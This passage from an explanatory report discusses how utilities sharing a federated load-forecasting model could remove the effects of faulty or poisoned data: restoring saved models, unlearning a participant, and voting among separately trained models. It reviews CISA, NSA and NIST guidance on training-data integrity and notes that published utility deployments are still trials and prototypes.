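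The surest remedy is to return to a model saved before the contamination began. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners, advises operators to define a known good state so that they can tell when to restore a system from backup. Restoring that model removes every trace of the contamination, but it also discards anything learned from sound data after the model was saved.

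Restoring an earlier model works best when the fault has a clear start. For the Irish readings, a supplier could have restored its model from 5 March and trained it again once ESB Networks had corrected the figures. When a pressure gauge drifts slowly, the error has no clear start. If the company goes back too far, it loses months of training, and if it doesn't go back far enough, it keeps part of the error.

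### Removing one participant's influence

Unlearning means removing the effect of particular data from a trained model. NIST distinguishes exact unlearning, which retrains the model from scratch or from a saved point, from approximate unlearning, which adjusts the parameters of the existing model. Exact methods give stronger guarantees but take more computation. In a federation, they also require the remaining participants to join in the retraining. Ten companies could arrange that, but if the participants are thousands of meters, they might no longer have the old readings that retraining needs.

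Subtracting a bad participant's stored updates can leave the model far from the correct value. In the ten-utility example, with a step size of 0.5, the shared value is almost exactly 1.1 after twenty rounds. The faulty utility's contributions add up to 1.01, so subtracting them leaves 0.09, when the correct value is 1.00. This happens because the other nine utilities had been pulling the value down to counter the faulty one, and those corrections are still in the model.

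Excluding the faulty utility and continuing to train works much better here. Each further round halves the remaining error, so ten rounds reduce it from 0.1 to about 0.0001.

Carrying on does not, however, correct errors in anything that only the excluded participant had data about. Suppose all ten utilities serve a warm region, and one has the clock fault described earlier, which records July's air-conditioning load as January's. If that utility leaves, the heating parameter stays wrong because the other nine have no cold-day data to correct it. Subtraction works perfectly in this case because no other utility had changed that parameter.

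NIST describes the same pattern with backdoors. It says most fade if the attackers stop taking part regularly, but those in seldom-used parameters last longer. So a utility that has excluded a bad participant should test the model on rare conditions before trusting it again. If it has no data for those conditions, it should retrain from a clean starting point.

A compromise is to start from a clean model and reuse the honest participants' old updates, with a little new training to correct them. This saves time, but it is hard to confirm that the result matches a full retraining without doing one.

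Voting makes it easy to remove a contaminated utility's influence. If eleven utilities each trained their own model, they would delete the contaminated one, and the other ten would be unaffected by its data. If ten utilities trained models in pairs, they would delete the nine of 45 models trained on the contaminated utility's data.

### Official guidance on training data

Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US, Australia, the UK and Germany, published the CISA guidance in December 2025. It covers AI in operational technology, which means the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. Following it is voluntary. Its advice on training data includes:

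- knowing where the data are, keeping them under the organisation's control and restricting who can change them
- protecting them from deliberate and accidental poisoning
- having people who know the equipment help to select the data
- making sure that the company's data integrity programme covers its AI systems.

The guidance does not mention federated learning. It warns that collecting operational data in one place "creates its own risk", because an intruder could use the collection to plan a more precise attack on the equipment. That is a reason to protect the data from theft, but it is not evidence that keeping data apart would reduce the errors a model learns from.

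CISA and its partners also warn that a model may retain measurements from its training data longer than the original system would. Sharing a model through federated learning extends that risk beyond the company, even though the readings themselves are not shared.

The earlier NSA sheet mentions federated learning as one of several privacy techniques. It recommends combining it with secure multiparty computation, which would make it harder for the server to filter contaminated updates. For poisoned data, the sheet recommends other measures, including having several distinct models reach a consensus. It calls this "collaborative learning", a name also used for federated learning, but the method is much closer to the voting described above.

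NIST is the least encouraging source on federated learning. Its chapter on poisoning describes federated learning as the setting for most attacks that use false updates, and does not list it as a defence. NIST lists Byzantine-resilient aggregation as a mitigation but warns that motivated attackers can get past it. Clipping and differential privacy help to some extent but reduce accuracy. The chapter does list voting among models trained on separate parts of the data as a defence with a guarantee.

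CISA's advice on failure applies to any of these arrangements. It says operators should set limits beyond which they stop using the AI system and return to conventional methods, and staff should practise checking its output against other sensors. A utility could, for example, switch its load forecast back to last week's demand adjusted for temperature whenever the model's error passes a set level. The guidance also tells companies to consider, before adopting AI, whether an established method would meet their needs.

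### Federated training in operation

No utility appears to have publicly reported relying on federated training in daily operation. Some may do so without announcing it, but the published examples are proposals, prototypes and trials.

Several papers on federated learning come from State Grid, China's largest electricity network company. In *Federated Learning in Big Data Application and Sharing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues at its customer service centre propose a common model for its affiliated companies, which cannot each build a good model from their own data. In *A federated LSTM network for load forecasting using multi-source data*, Wang, Xin and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for its Hebei subsidiary, develop a forecaster that encrypts what participants send.

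TM Forum's *CSPs use privacy computing to support green energy grid* describes a trial of a platform that combines data from telecom companies and China's national grid, and reports that it reduced load forecast error from 3.23% to 0.87%. "Privacy computing" includes techniques other than federated learning, and it is unclear which one the platform used. The improvement may come from adding the telecom data, and it does not show whether the platform can resist bad readings.

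Work elsewhere is also at the research stage. *Federated learning for critical electrical infrastructure* (Ghosh and Mittal, 2026) studies how several utilities could jointly predict when substation equipment needs maintenance. *A Real-Time Implementation and Validation of Federated Learning for Grid Services*, from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, notes that little research had examined whether federated learning is feasible for the grid.

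There is therefore no public record of how a working federation handled a fault like the ones in Ireland and Auckland. A company that wants to try federated learning could run the shared model alongside its existing forecast for a full year, to compare them at both winter and summer peaks. It could also corrupt a copy of its own data to see how much the shared model changes.
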